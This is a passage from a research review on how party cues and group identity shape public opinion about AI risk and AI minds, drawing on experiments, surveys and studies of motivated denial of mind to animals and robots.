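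Comparable polls from other countries would help separate these explanations, but no one seems to have published repeated results broken down by party. The Toronto survey described earlier measured opinion only once. The most useful case would be a country where power changed hands while the main parties held the same position on AI. If supporters of the losing party became more worried anyway, distrust of the new government would be a better explanation than party cues about AI.

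## Experiments that vary group identity or party cues in questions about AI

To test whether a party cue changes people's opinions of AI, experimenters randomly choose who sees it. Polls cannot show whether a cue had this effect, because the people who heard it may also differ from others in age, news sources and trust in government. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups similar in other respects, including ones nobody thought to measure, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the cue. Experimenters cannot assign people to a party, but they can compare how members of each party react.

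Random assignment can show that a cue mattered, but not whether it worked through loyalty or by giving people useful information.

### When an AI seems to favor the other party

The most relevant experiment, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), tested how people respond to an AI's arguments about economics. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants rated how strongly they held the belief from 0 to 4, discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds, and rated it again. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

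Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

| Screen | Average fall in the mistaken belief |
|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 points |
| A note that AI can be biased and that companies try to correct this | Almost the same as with no information |
| A warning that ChatGPT's training data favor the other party | 0.93 points |
| A similar warning, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party | 0.86 points |

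The facts about Altman were true in both versions. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. This stronger warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 40%, and the milder one made it 23% less persuasive. The share of participants who gave up the mistaken belief completely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one.

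ChatGPT still changed many minds, and some of the drop in persuasion may have been reasonable, because people should trust a source less when they learn it is biased. But the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief suited the participant's party. A Republican should find the claim that rent control fails more believable when it comes from a supposedly left-leaning program, because the claim goes against the program's bias. The drop in both cases is some evidence that participants were reacting to whose side the program seemed to be on, although many may not have known which party usually supports rent control.

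In the transcripts, participants who saw the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret as a sign of motivated reasoning. But a careful person might also question an adviser more closely after hearing that it is unreliable. Telling some participants that ChatGPT favored their own party would have helped separate these explanations. If that warning had reduced persuasion just as much, dislike of the other party would be a poor explanation.

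Strong partisans did not react significantly more than weak ones, and neither did people especially hostile to the other party. This counts against identity protection, but only slightly, because the sample was too small for a precise comparison. If half the participants were strong partisans, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between strong and weak partisans only if the difference was at least 0.31 standard deviations. The stronger warning's average effect was just 0.22, so the study could easily have missed an effect twice as large among strong partisans as among weak ones.

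The stronger warning also lowered trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and support for politicians using AI to learn about policy by 0.24. The general note about bias had no detectable effect on persuasion. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning helped people resist persuasion. The note in the economics experiment also told participants that companies were working to reduce bias, which may have reassured them.

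### Fact-checkers with a political slant

People do not always discount an AI whose political leaning differs from their own. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...*, built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model. They restricted one to left-leaning news outlets and the other to right-leaning ones, and told each to reflect the ideology of its sources. In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, then checked four of the headlines with each chatbot.

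Trust in a chatbot rose by an average of 0.93 points when it correctly called a headline true and fell by 0.78 points when it correctly called one false. For false headlines, it made no significant difference whether participants thought the chatbot shared their politics. For true headlines, this mattered mainly when the headline was politically distant from the participant, in which case a chatbot that also seemed distant raised trust less than one that seemed closer to the middle.

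In the second experiment, 293 people chose which chatbot to use, and 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People may therefore prefer sources on their own side but still learn from the other side when they encounter it. The chatbots' mistakes also misled people. In the first experiment, trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 points when a chatbot wrongly called it false.

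The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. He and colleagues told participants which outlets each chatbot used, but did not warn them that a chatbot was biased against their party. People may also change their minds about a headline more easily than they give up a belief about the economy.

An AI product's name alone may sometimes act as a party cue. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, showed fact-checks by two chatbots to 1,592 Americans. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, made by Elon Musk's company, Democrats and Republicans responded differently. Their responses to Perplexity, a less politically charged product, did not differ by party in this way. Party loyalty could explain the difference with Grok, but Democrats and Republicans may also have heard different things about its accuracy.

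### Party labels on AI policies

No one seems to have published an experiment that randomly attaches a party's endorsement to the same AI policy or claim about AI risk, though a few studies come close.

In June 2024, for *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) told some of 4,451 Americans that Democratic candidates had used AI to deceive voters, told others the same about Republican candidates, and gave the rest no information. Democrats and Republicans recognized that their own party had broken the rules of fair campaigning, but they did not like their party any less. The researchers suggest that motivated reasoning protected the parties. But supporters of the other party and independents did not lower their opinion of the accused party either, so loyalty is not needed to explain the result.

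They also asked whether governments should immediately halt the development of powerful AI. Among people given no information, 28% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans agreed. Democrats became more likely to agree after reading about the deception, whichever party the story blamed. This suggests they weren't judging the danger of AI by whether the story made their own party look bad.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an experiment by the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes a federal ban on state AI laws. Toscano and Stone surveyed about 6,200 Americans and asked each about one hypothetical candidate with a randomly assigned party and position on AI. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, his supporters said they would be less likely to vote for a Republican who wanted to block state AI laws, but in the states where he did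 worst, his supporters favored Republicans who wanted to block them. Trump had recently signed an order directing his advisers to propose a light federal framework for AI, after Republican leaders twice failed to pass a ban on state AI laws.

This suggests that Republicans do not automatically adopt their leaders' position on AI. But survey participants were not told what Trump thought, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote. The experiment also tested whether a position on AI affects support for a candidate, rather than whether a party affects opinions about AI.

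The same survey could easily have tested a leader's influence directly. It showed respondents real quotations without the speakers' names, and 44% agreed with one from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI works against the working man, while 35% agreed with one from David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that the government should clear away red tape for AI companies. If a random half of respondents had seen the names, the difference between the two halves in Republicans' answers would have measured how much the names mattered.

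Political messages about AI can also change opinions without a party label. Battiston and colleagues asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read a statement by a fictitious politician. An optimistic statement about AI and automation reduced support for government intervention by 2.6 percentage points, and a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points. The statements had more effect on people whose earlier beliefs they contradicted, which narrowed disagreement. This may be partly because people with extreme views have more room to move toward the middle. Repeating the experiment with party labels would show whether people become less open to such arguments when they come from an opposing party.

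*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another experiment, which varies whether a proposed AI rule aims at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies write it, and whether it is national or international. Researchers could adapt it by adding a party sponsor, which would show how much the party label matters compared with the content of the rule.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* summarizes a 2016 study by Mullinix in which some participants saw no party endorsements, some saw each party endorse its usual position, and some saw the endorsements reversed. If Republicans support a policy when their own party endorses it and oppose the same policy when Democrats endorse it, the policy's content cannot explain the change. Participants should find reversed endorsements easier to believe for AI than for taxes, because politicians in the same party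 still disagree about AI.

Even a large effect in such an experiment might not carry over to everyday life. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that cues in real news stories barely changed people's views on policy, although experiments with artificial cues commonly find strong effects. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, note that the effect of party cues varies greatly between contexts. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports that corrections made vaccines seem less harmful only when they came from a source in the reader's own party. We could therefore learn little about other AI policies from an experiment on one.

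### Wang's trial of economic and cultural identity

Another way to test identity protection is to remind people of a group they belong to without telling them anything about AI. Wang (2026) registered a trial of this kind, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, in August. Participants first say what consequences they expect AI to have. A random third then identify with an economic group and reflect on related experiences, another third do the same for a cultural group, and the rest skip this step. Everyone then answers policy questions about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, and divides $100 among four organizations that work on different economic and social problems.

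The trial was due to end on November 1, 2026, and Wang does not seem to have published any results. If the cultural exercise leads people to give more money to fight discrimination, it will have changed their priorities, but that would not show that they judged evidence unfairly. The registration describes asking participants about AI's expected consequences only before the exercise, so the trial may not reveal whether thinking about identity changes beliefs about facts.

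The trial is also small, as Wang plans to recruit only 600 to 800 people. With 600, each version would have about 200 participants, and the standard error of the difference between two versions would be √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10 standard deviations. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, which is 2.8 times the standard error.

Polarization is harder to detect because it requires an interaction, in which the exercise affects one group differently from another. For example, reflecting on cultural identity might make conservatives less supportive of an AI policy and progressives more supportive. Testing this means comparing four sets of about 100 people, which doubles the standard error to √(4/100) = 0.20. The smallest interaction the trial can reliably detect is then 0.56 standard deviations, or 0.49 with 800 people.

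These are large effects for a short writing exercise. The stronger warning about ChatGPT, which included damaging facts about its maker, had an effect of only 0.22. If the true interaction in Wang's trial is 0.2, a sample of 600 has about a 17% chance of detecting it, so a null result would be weak evidence against it. A positive result could also mislead, because an estimate would have to reach about 0.39, nearly twice the true size, to be statistically significant. Reliably detecting an interaction of 0.2 would take about 4,700 people.

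### A numeracy test for AI

No one seems to have published a version of the skin-cream experiment that uses data about AI. Such a test could ask whether AI companies have fewer serious incidents when they must pass an outside safety test. Participants might see these invented counts:

| | Incidents fell | Incidents rose | Share where incidents fell (not shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that had to pass the test | 186 | 62 | 75.0% |
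| Companies that did not | 96 | 16 | 85.7% |

As in the skin cream problem, the large number in the top left suggests the wrong answer, and swapping the column headings reverses the correct answer. A neutral version could use the same numbers in a question about a new cooling system and computer breakdowns.

Researchers would first have to check that each answer favors one party, because Democrats and Republicans agree about many AI questions. He and colleagues checked their 200 headlines by asking a separate group of 356 people how good each would be for either party if it were true, and dropped the 43 that favored neither. If no AI question passed this check, researchers would need to study other groups, such as people who work at AI companies and people who campaign against them.

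About a week before seeing the table, participants would estimate how likely testing is to reduce incidents. They would also estimate how often the institute supplying the data would report a benefit if testing worked, and how often it would do so if testing did not work. The researchers could then calculate how far each possible result should move each participant's belief.

After seeing the table, participants would say what it shows and, separately, what they now believe. If they responded more strongly to welcome results and less strongly to unwelcome ones than their earlier figures justified, neither their stated prior beliefs nor distrust of the source could explain the difference. Some randomly chosen participants would also see percentages next to the counts, so difficulty with arithmetic would be unlikely to explain any mistakes they made.

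The new subject also allows a test that would be difficult with gun control, where most people already know their party's position. Researchers could randomly assign Republicans to hear about Republican politicians who support mandatory testing or about ones who oppose it. The two groups would have similar beliefs about testing beforehand, so if they read the same table differently, even with the percentages printed, the party cue would be the likely cause.

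An experiment that varies party cues in questions about AI would need a large sample. In the AmeriSpeak study, participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics. If about 40% of participants answered correctly overall, and a party cue created a gap of that size where there had been none, the experiment would need about 3,500 people to detect it with 80% power. It would need many more to test whether the gap also grows with numeracy.

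## What surveys show about belief in AI minds and moral status

In the surveys published so far, people's politics hardly predict whether or when they expect a machine to have feelings. Politics are a slightly better predictor of how people think such a machine should be treated. Yet belief in AI minds seems prone to identity-protective reasoning, because there is no agreed test for whether an AI system feels anything, so people who adopt their group's view run little risk of being proved wrong.

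### What AI researchers and the public expect

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024, asking both groups the same questions. It defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view on the world, which includes seeing, hearing, and feeling pleasure or pain. The adults came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, with quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The researchers had published in leading machine-learning venues in 2022. Only 6% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation did not mention minds, so the sample probably isn't limited to researchers who already cared about the subject.

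Some respondents estimated the probability that AI would have subjective experience by a given date, and others estimated the year by which that probability would reach a given level. Everyone also estimated the chance that AI would never have subjective experience.

| Median answer | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
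| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that it never will | 10% | 25% |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |

The two medians are close, but answers varied widely within each group. For 2100, the standard deviation was 34 percentage points among researchers and 36 among the public. If the answers had been spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the standard deviation would have been 29, so many people must have chosen figures near one end or the other. The group averages were 61% and 58%, so knowing that someone was an AI researcher would barely have helped predict their answer.

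The public and researchers differed more about emotion. When Dreksler and colleagues asked about separate mental capacities, 52% of the public and 26% of researchers said AI would never have emotions. The figures were 47% and 21% for the ability to feel positive or negative states such as happiness and pain. Only 24% of the public and 12% of researchers said AI would never have subjective experience, but the definition at that point in the survey was shorter and did not mention pleasure or pain. The level of public skepticism in a survey therefore depends a good deal on how the pollster describes a mind.

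Neither group strongly supported protecting the welfare of a machine that had experiences for the machine's own sake. On a scale from −2 to 2, average support was 0.10 among the public and 0.15 among researchers. Animals scored 1.61 and 1.43, and even businesses scored slightly higher than the machine. Most people in both groups thought such a machine should be accountable for its actions, but few wanted it to have civil rights such as voting.

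The public was more cautious than researchers about building AI with subjective experience. Among the public, 41% said developers should never do so, compared with 17% of researchers, and 66% wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of researchers. It is unclear from these answers whether people wanted to protect humans or the machines, but an experiment in the same study suggests that people give some weight to the machines' welfare. Participants imagined that they worked at a company and had come to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Their support for the project was 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale if they read that it had no safeguards against painful experiences than if they read nothing about safeguards.

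### The AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute, which researches digital minds, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. The latest results, from November and December 2024, appear in Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample*. Among 1,099 American adults, 17% said that sentient AI already existed, 45% said it did not, and 38% were not sure. A quarter thought sentient AI was impossible. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions another wave in 2025, but its results do not seem to be out yet.

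Both surveys found a large skeptical or unsure majority and a minority of believers. The 17% is consistent with the other survey, in which 18% of the sample thought AI was already more likely than not to have subjective experience. The public's median estimate there was 5%, but a minority gave high figures, which raised the average to 16%.

In the AIMS survey, support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, though Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about trends. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 31% of the public favored a government ban on AI with subjective experience, and 41% opposed one. The results differ partly because the AIMS percentages leave out people who had no opinion, and partly because of the choice of sample. Pauketat and colleagues also gave their survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, of whom 57% supported a ban and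 11% thought sentient AI existed.

The Prolific sample was more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI than the nationally representative one, yet it showed less moral concern for AI. One would expect the opposite if moral concern for machines were mainly a liberal or secular attitude. Demographic differences, including politics, explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern.

### Do these beliefs divide along political or religious lines?

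Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, asked 1,061 American adults how far the law should protect nine groups, including sentient AI, meaning AI that could feel pleasure and pain, if it existed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average for sentient AI was 50. Only corporations scored lower, at 48, while animals scored 73 and the environment 85. About a third of respondents thought at least some sentient AIs would count as persons whom the law should protect, and about a third thought they should be able to sue.

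Liberals were more likely than conservatives to accept AI personhood. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale, which the researchers coded from −3 (strongly conservative) to 3 (strongly liberal). They then fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of accepting personhood = a + 0.098 × politics

If a third of centrists accept personhood, the model implies that about 38% of moderate liberals (2 on the scale) and 29% of moderate conservatives (−2) do too. That gap is 9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 15. The gap between the strongest liberals and the strongest conservatives is about 13 points.

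Liberals also wanted more legal protection for sentient AI. The coefficient Martínez and Winter report for this result is probably a misprint, since it is far too large to be the effect of politics. Its p-value implies a correlation of about 0.13, in which case politics would explain less than 2% of the variation in people's answers. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly on the right to sue.

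The later surveys fit this pattern. In the study by Dreksler and colleagues, neither politics nor religiosity significantly predicted when members of the public expected AI to have subjective experience. But people further to the right were less supportive of giving such a system legal protection, care or computing resources, and right-leaning AI researchers were also less supportive of protecting its welfare. A rough calculation from the AIMS comparison of the two samples suggests that each step toward the liberal end of a five-point scale went with about 0.16 points more support for treating sentient AI well, on an agreement scale where the average was about 4. The same calculation suggests almost no link between political orientation and how much mind people perceived in AI.

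*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022), a smaller study of 300 Americans, also found little effect of politics on beliefs about minds. It tested about 20 possible predictors. The table gives standardized coefficients, which show how many standard deviations an opinion changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. For religion, the coefficient compares people who have one with people who don't.

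| Predictor | Mind perceived in future AI | Excluding AI from moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| Political orientation | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Having no religion | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Identifying as a science fiction fan | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| Prejudice against AI for not being biological | −0.30 | 0.48 |

The link between politics and moral exclusion was not quite statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of politics on mind perception, but politics is very unlikely to have as large an effect as being a science fiction fan.

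Being a fan is also a group identity, and the researchers measured it as one, but it may have little to do with identity protection. Fans have spent more time than most people imagining machines with feelings, and they are unlikely to lose friends for doubting that real machines will have feelings. The strong result for prejudice against non-biological beings is less informative, because disliking AI for what it is made of is already close to excluding it from moral concern.

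Religion is more clearly linked to views on policy than to belief. Dreksler and colleagues found that more religious members of the public were more likely to favor regulating or banning AI with subjective experience, while more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage its development. If religious teaching about human uniqueness were driving both groups' views, they should have leaned the same way, although the result for researchers comes from a small sample.

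No poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published a party breakdown of belief in AI minds, so comparisons with the party gaps on risk have to cross several years and different measures of politics:

| Opinion | When | Who holds it more | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some sentient AIs would be persons | Published 2021 | Liberals | About 9 |
| Worried about AI ending humanity | 2026 | Liberals | 17 |
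| AI's risks are very serious | September 2026 | Democrats | 24 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | Published 2026 | Neither party | 1 |

The last row comes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats held this view. The gap on personhood is therefore smaller than the largest gaps on risk, but larger than some others. General attitudes to AI also cannot explain the personhood gap. Republicans were the more worried party in 2021, and if conservatives had simply exaggerated the powers of a technology they feared, they would have been more likely than liberals to see AI systems as persons.

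Sincere values can explain most of this, since the political differences concern what people owe to a feeling machine. Martínez and Winter relate the differences they found to earlier findings that liberals extend empathy to a wider range of beings. On questions of fact, where identity protection would show, liberals and conservatives gave similar forecasts. But right-leaning members of the public placed less importance than others on the opinions of neuroscientists, moral philosophers and philosophers of mind in deciding whether an AI has experiences. If those experts announced that some AI system probably did, the left and right might give the announcement different weight and come to disagree.

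### Caviola's forecast of division

Lucius Caviola, a psychologist who worked on the survey of AI researchers, expects disagreement about AI minds to become a serious social conflict. Caviola's *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* (2026) argues that people will not come to agree, for three reasons.

Consciousness is hard to define and nobody knows how to measure it, so the kind of evidence that would settle an ordinary factual dispute may never arrive.

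His second reason is that people will have opposite incentives, which an earlier essay, *AI rights will divide us*, describes at length. Companies could earn trillions of dollars from AI workers they own, and would lose that income if the workers owned themselves. Customers may not want to pay more to spare a machine suffering, and people worried about AI safety may fear that an AI with rights would be harder to control. On the other side, millions of people may become attached to AI companions that listen to them, remember them and perhaps ask for protection.

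Caviola's last reason is that AI systems behave much more like humans than one would expect from their inner workings. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening may find it obvious that it has feelings, while an expert who knows how it produces its answers may find the opposite obvious. He also allows for the reverse, in which experts find good reasons to suspect a mind in a system that everyone else sees as a mere tool.

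Surveys support parts of this argument, but the conflict itself is still a forecast:

| Part of the argument | Observed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed measure | Researchers and the public both put the chance of recognizing AI experience at about 60% | Experts will still disagree when systems are more advanced |
| Opposite incentives | Frequent users of AI favor more protection for it | Owners will resist protections, and attached users will demand them |
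| Humanlike behavior | The public is more likely than researchers to think that skilled work requires experience | AI that does such work will convince many people that it feels |
| Social division | Wide disagreement within every group, with small political gaps | Political polarization, unstable regulation and international tension |

The third row is based on a question about what AI would need to match a skilled human. Among people who gave an opinion, 73% of the public thought that working as a therapist required subjective experience, compared with 46% of researchers. The figures were 65% and 35% for acting as a fair judge, and 33% and 21% for holding a convincing online conversation. When an AI does one of these things well, a person who thought it required experience can conclude either that the AI has experience or that the task doesn't require it. Caviola (2025) suggests in *The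 Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* that today's widespread skepticism may not last. AIMS shows little sign of change yet, but its latest published wave is two years old, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

The evidence on incentives is weaker. Frequent users may favor protecting AI because they have grown attached to it, but people who already like AI also use it more. None of these surveys measured how people's views change when protecting AI would cost them money. People who support a ban on sentient AI may also disagree later. Some probably want the ban because sentient AI could suffer, and others because it could be dangerous. If someone builds such a system anyway, the first group may want to protect it and the second to shut it down.

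Disagreement can also be wide without dividing society. People disagree strongly about whether there is life on other planets, but few choose their friends based on that belief. For Kahan's theory to apply, a belief about AI minds would have to become a recognized sign of belonging to some group. The lack of a measure isn't enough to cause this, nor is it necessary, since Americans are divided over climate change despite extensive measurement. The split also need not be between left and right. Caviola's reasons point at least as much to one between people who are attached to AI companions and people who are not, or between the public and experts.

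### Public positions that could become cues

Three public positions on AI minds are now prominent enough for people to learn which one their side prefers. One belongs to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and it takes inexpensive precautions for that reason. In 2025 it began to assess the welfare of its models. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* describes the unusual care Anthropic took in retiring Claude Opus 3, an older model with admirers. In October 2026, as Business Standard reported, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban took effect on November 12 and covers only extreme cases, so users can still lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research.

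Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, holds that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In 2025 he called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous", as quoted by Dreksler and colleagues. He later argued, according to TechSpot in December 2026, that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This second argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious, so someone who thinks that Claude might suffer could still share the worry.

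Pope Leo XIV objects on different grounds. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists on October 30, 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI* notes that his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, also discusses AI consciousness. The public may not have thought through who answers for harm. Most people in the 2024 survey wanted an AI with experiences to be held accountable for its own actions, but the Pope is concerned that the humans behind it would then escape blame.

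All three also have reasons unrelated to group loyalty, and the two companies have commercial interests in how the public sees their products. None of the three positions is associated with an American party. Anthropic's might come to seem partisan because of the company's dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of its models. In YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026), 64% of Democrats supported letting AI companies restrict how the military uses their tools and 10% opposed it, while 24% of Republicans supported it and 47% opposed it. If Democrats come to see Anthropic as an ally, they may become more open to its views on model welfare. But Democrats have also become more suspicious of AI companies, and might dismiss talk of a model's feelings as marketing.

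The Pope's influence is just as hard to predict, since his church has members in both parties. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo and Senator Hawley than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. But the survey left out the speakers' names, so it cannot show how the Pope's name affects people's answers. To test that, a survey could show Catholic respondents one of his statements about AI, name him as the speaker to a random half, and then ask everyone how likely it is that an AI could suffer.

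## Experiments on the motives for denying or granting minds to AI

Surveys show how many people believe that an AI has a mind, but not whether they have a motive for their answer. Testing for a motive requires experimenters to change what people would gain or lose by seeing a mind, while keeping the evidence the same. Psychologists have come closest to doing this in studies of how people judge the minds of animals they eat.

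### The animals people eat

Most people like meat but dislike harming animals. They can ease this conflict, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, by deciding that the animals can't feel or understand much. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave people either dried beef or dried nuts. Those who ate the beef then assigned a cow lower moral status than those who ate the nuts.

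Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, followed this with three studies of Australian students. In one, 71 students rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as pain, memory and planning. The more mind they saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80). People may prefer to eat animals with simpler minds, so this does not show a motive for denying minds to animals.

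Next, 66 meat eaters rated the minds of a cow and a sheep, both shown standing in grass. They read that one animal would be moved to graze in other paddocks, and that the other would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. On a seven-point scale, the grazing animal averaged 4.30 and the other 4.08. New information probably doesn't explain the difference, because meat eaters already know that people eat cows and sheep.

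The remaining study gives the best evidence of a motive. After rating a cow or a sheep, 120 students wrote an essay about how meat gets from the farm to the supermarket. The experimenters told some students that they would then taste beef or lamb, and others that they would taste apples. Both foods were on the table. While the experimenters went to get plates, the students rated a second animal, the one that matched the meat.

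| What students expected to taste | Mind rating before | Mind rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| Apples | 4.40 | 4.38 |

Everyone had thought about the same facts, but only the students who were about to eat meat lowered their ratings. Those who lowered them more also reported slightly less negative emotion.

*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters and got similar results. The correlation between mind and edibility was −0.45, and mind ratings fell by 0.30 standard deviations after people read about slaughter, compared with 0.40 in the original. In both versions of the slaughter study, everyone read about the grazing animal first, so the ratings may have fallen just because people were giving them a second time. The tasting experiment provides evidence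 against this, because ratings barely changed among students who expected to eat apples. But Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, so the best evidence of a motive still comes from its 120 students.

Bastian and colleagues describe meat eating as a valued cultural practice, but their experiment varied what participants were about to eat. It shows people using motivated reasoning to protect their appetite and a clear conscience, without any obvious threat to their standing in a group.

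### What carries over to AI

*What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) uses the case of animals as a guide to how people may respond to the idea of conscious AI. It highlights psychological, social and economic factors. The economic parallel is that people who benefit from an AI's unpaid work would feel more comfortable about it if they were sure the AI felt nothing.

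Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A chatbot can say it suffers, which a cow cannot, but it learned to talk from human writing, so its words may be persuasive without being good evidence. Cows have nervous systems and an evolutionary history much like ours, which makes their behavior a better guide to what they feel. Developers can also train an AI to claim or deny feelings, whereas farmers have no such control over what a cow expresses.

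People may also have less reason to feel guilty about using AI than about eating meat. The students in the meat experiments rated cows and sheep slightly above the middle of the scale. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI and non-AI entities, and judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated AI systems above inanimate objects but below ants in the ability to plan and act. Someone who thinks ChatGPT feels no more than a rock has no conflict to resolve in using it. Guilt could therefore become a stronger motive if people begin to suspect that the systems they use have feelings.

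De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, tested this kind of motive with an imaginary robot. Their 519 participants read that the robot was physically and mentally indistinguishable from a human, and watched a video in which it introduced itself. Some read nothing more, some also read that the robots eventually wear out and die, and others also read that people send the robots into radioactive mines, where the radiation kills them.

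| What participants read about the robots | Ability to understand harm (0–100) | Moral concern (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from humans | 47.21 | 51.14 |
| They also wear out and die | 48.58 | 49.49 |
| They also die working in radioactive mines | 40.05 | 35.32 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots mental abilities to feel better about using them for unpleasant work. Ratings of these abilities did not fall when the robots died naturally, so the mention of death alone cannot explain the result.

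But participants may have treated the mines as evidence about the robots' minds. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that the robots understand harm. She also thinks that people would send robots into such mines 45% of the time if the robots understood harm and 60% of the time if they did not. On learning about the mines, she should lower her estimate to 43%. This 7-point drop is about as large as the one in the experiment, if ratings on the scale work like probabilities. A reader who fully accepted that the robots were mentally indistinguishable from humans would have no reason to revise her estimate, but the average rating of 47 out of 100 suggests that many participants had not accepted this.

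The participants also had nothing to gain from the mines. A closer equivalent of the tasting experiment would show everyone the same evidence about an AI, then offer to pay some of them to treat it harshly and others to do an unrelated task. If only the people about to mistreat the AI lowered their ratings of its mind, neither new information nor a general dislike of machines could explain the change.

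Moral concern also fell by more than twice as much as perceived understanding. The researchers estimated that lower ratings of the robots' understanding accounted for only about 4 points of the 16-point drop in concern. Most of the drop must have had another cause, perhaps an assumption that whoever does dangerous work is expendable.

### Protecting what makes humans special

People could also have a motive to deny minds to machines they never use. Psychologists use the term "distinctiveness threat" for the feeling that something non-human endangers what makes humans special.

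Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for a reaction of this kind in *The AI Effect* (2023). According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people first rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 human traits in the study, but the gap was small for some "shared" traits and large for "distinctive" ones, such as personality and morality. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential to being human.

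This could be a defense against an unwelcome comparison, but people who felt no threat might answer the same way. If a machine can use logic, logic no longer sets humans apart, and someone asked what is essential to being human may reasonably emphasize traits that still do. The experiment also measured how people define humanity, so it does not show that they judged evidence about AI minds unfairly. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use AI routinely have stopped feeling threatened by its advances.

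Jakub Złotowski and colleagues studied the threat more directly in 2017. According to a summary in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025), describing a robot as autonomous made people see a greater threat to human uniqueness and to their own safety and resources. It also increased support for halting robotics research. An autonomous robot could take people's jobs or injure them, so the support for a halt may have had little to do with human identity.

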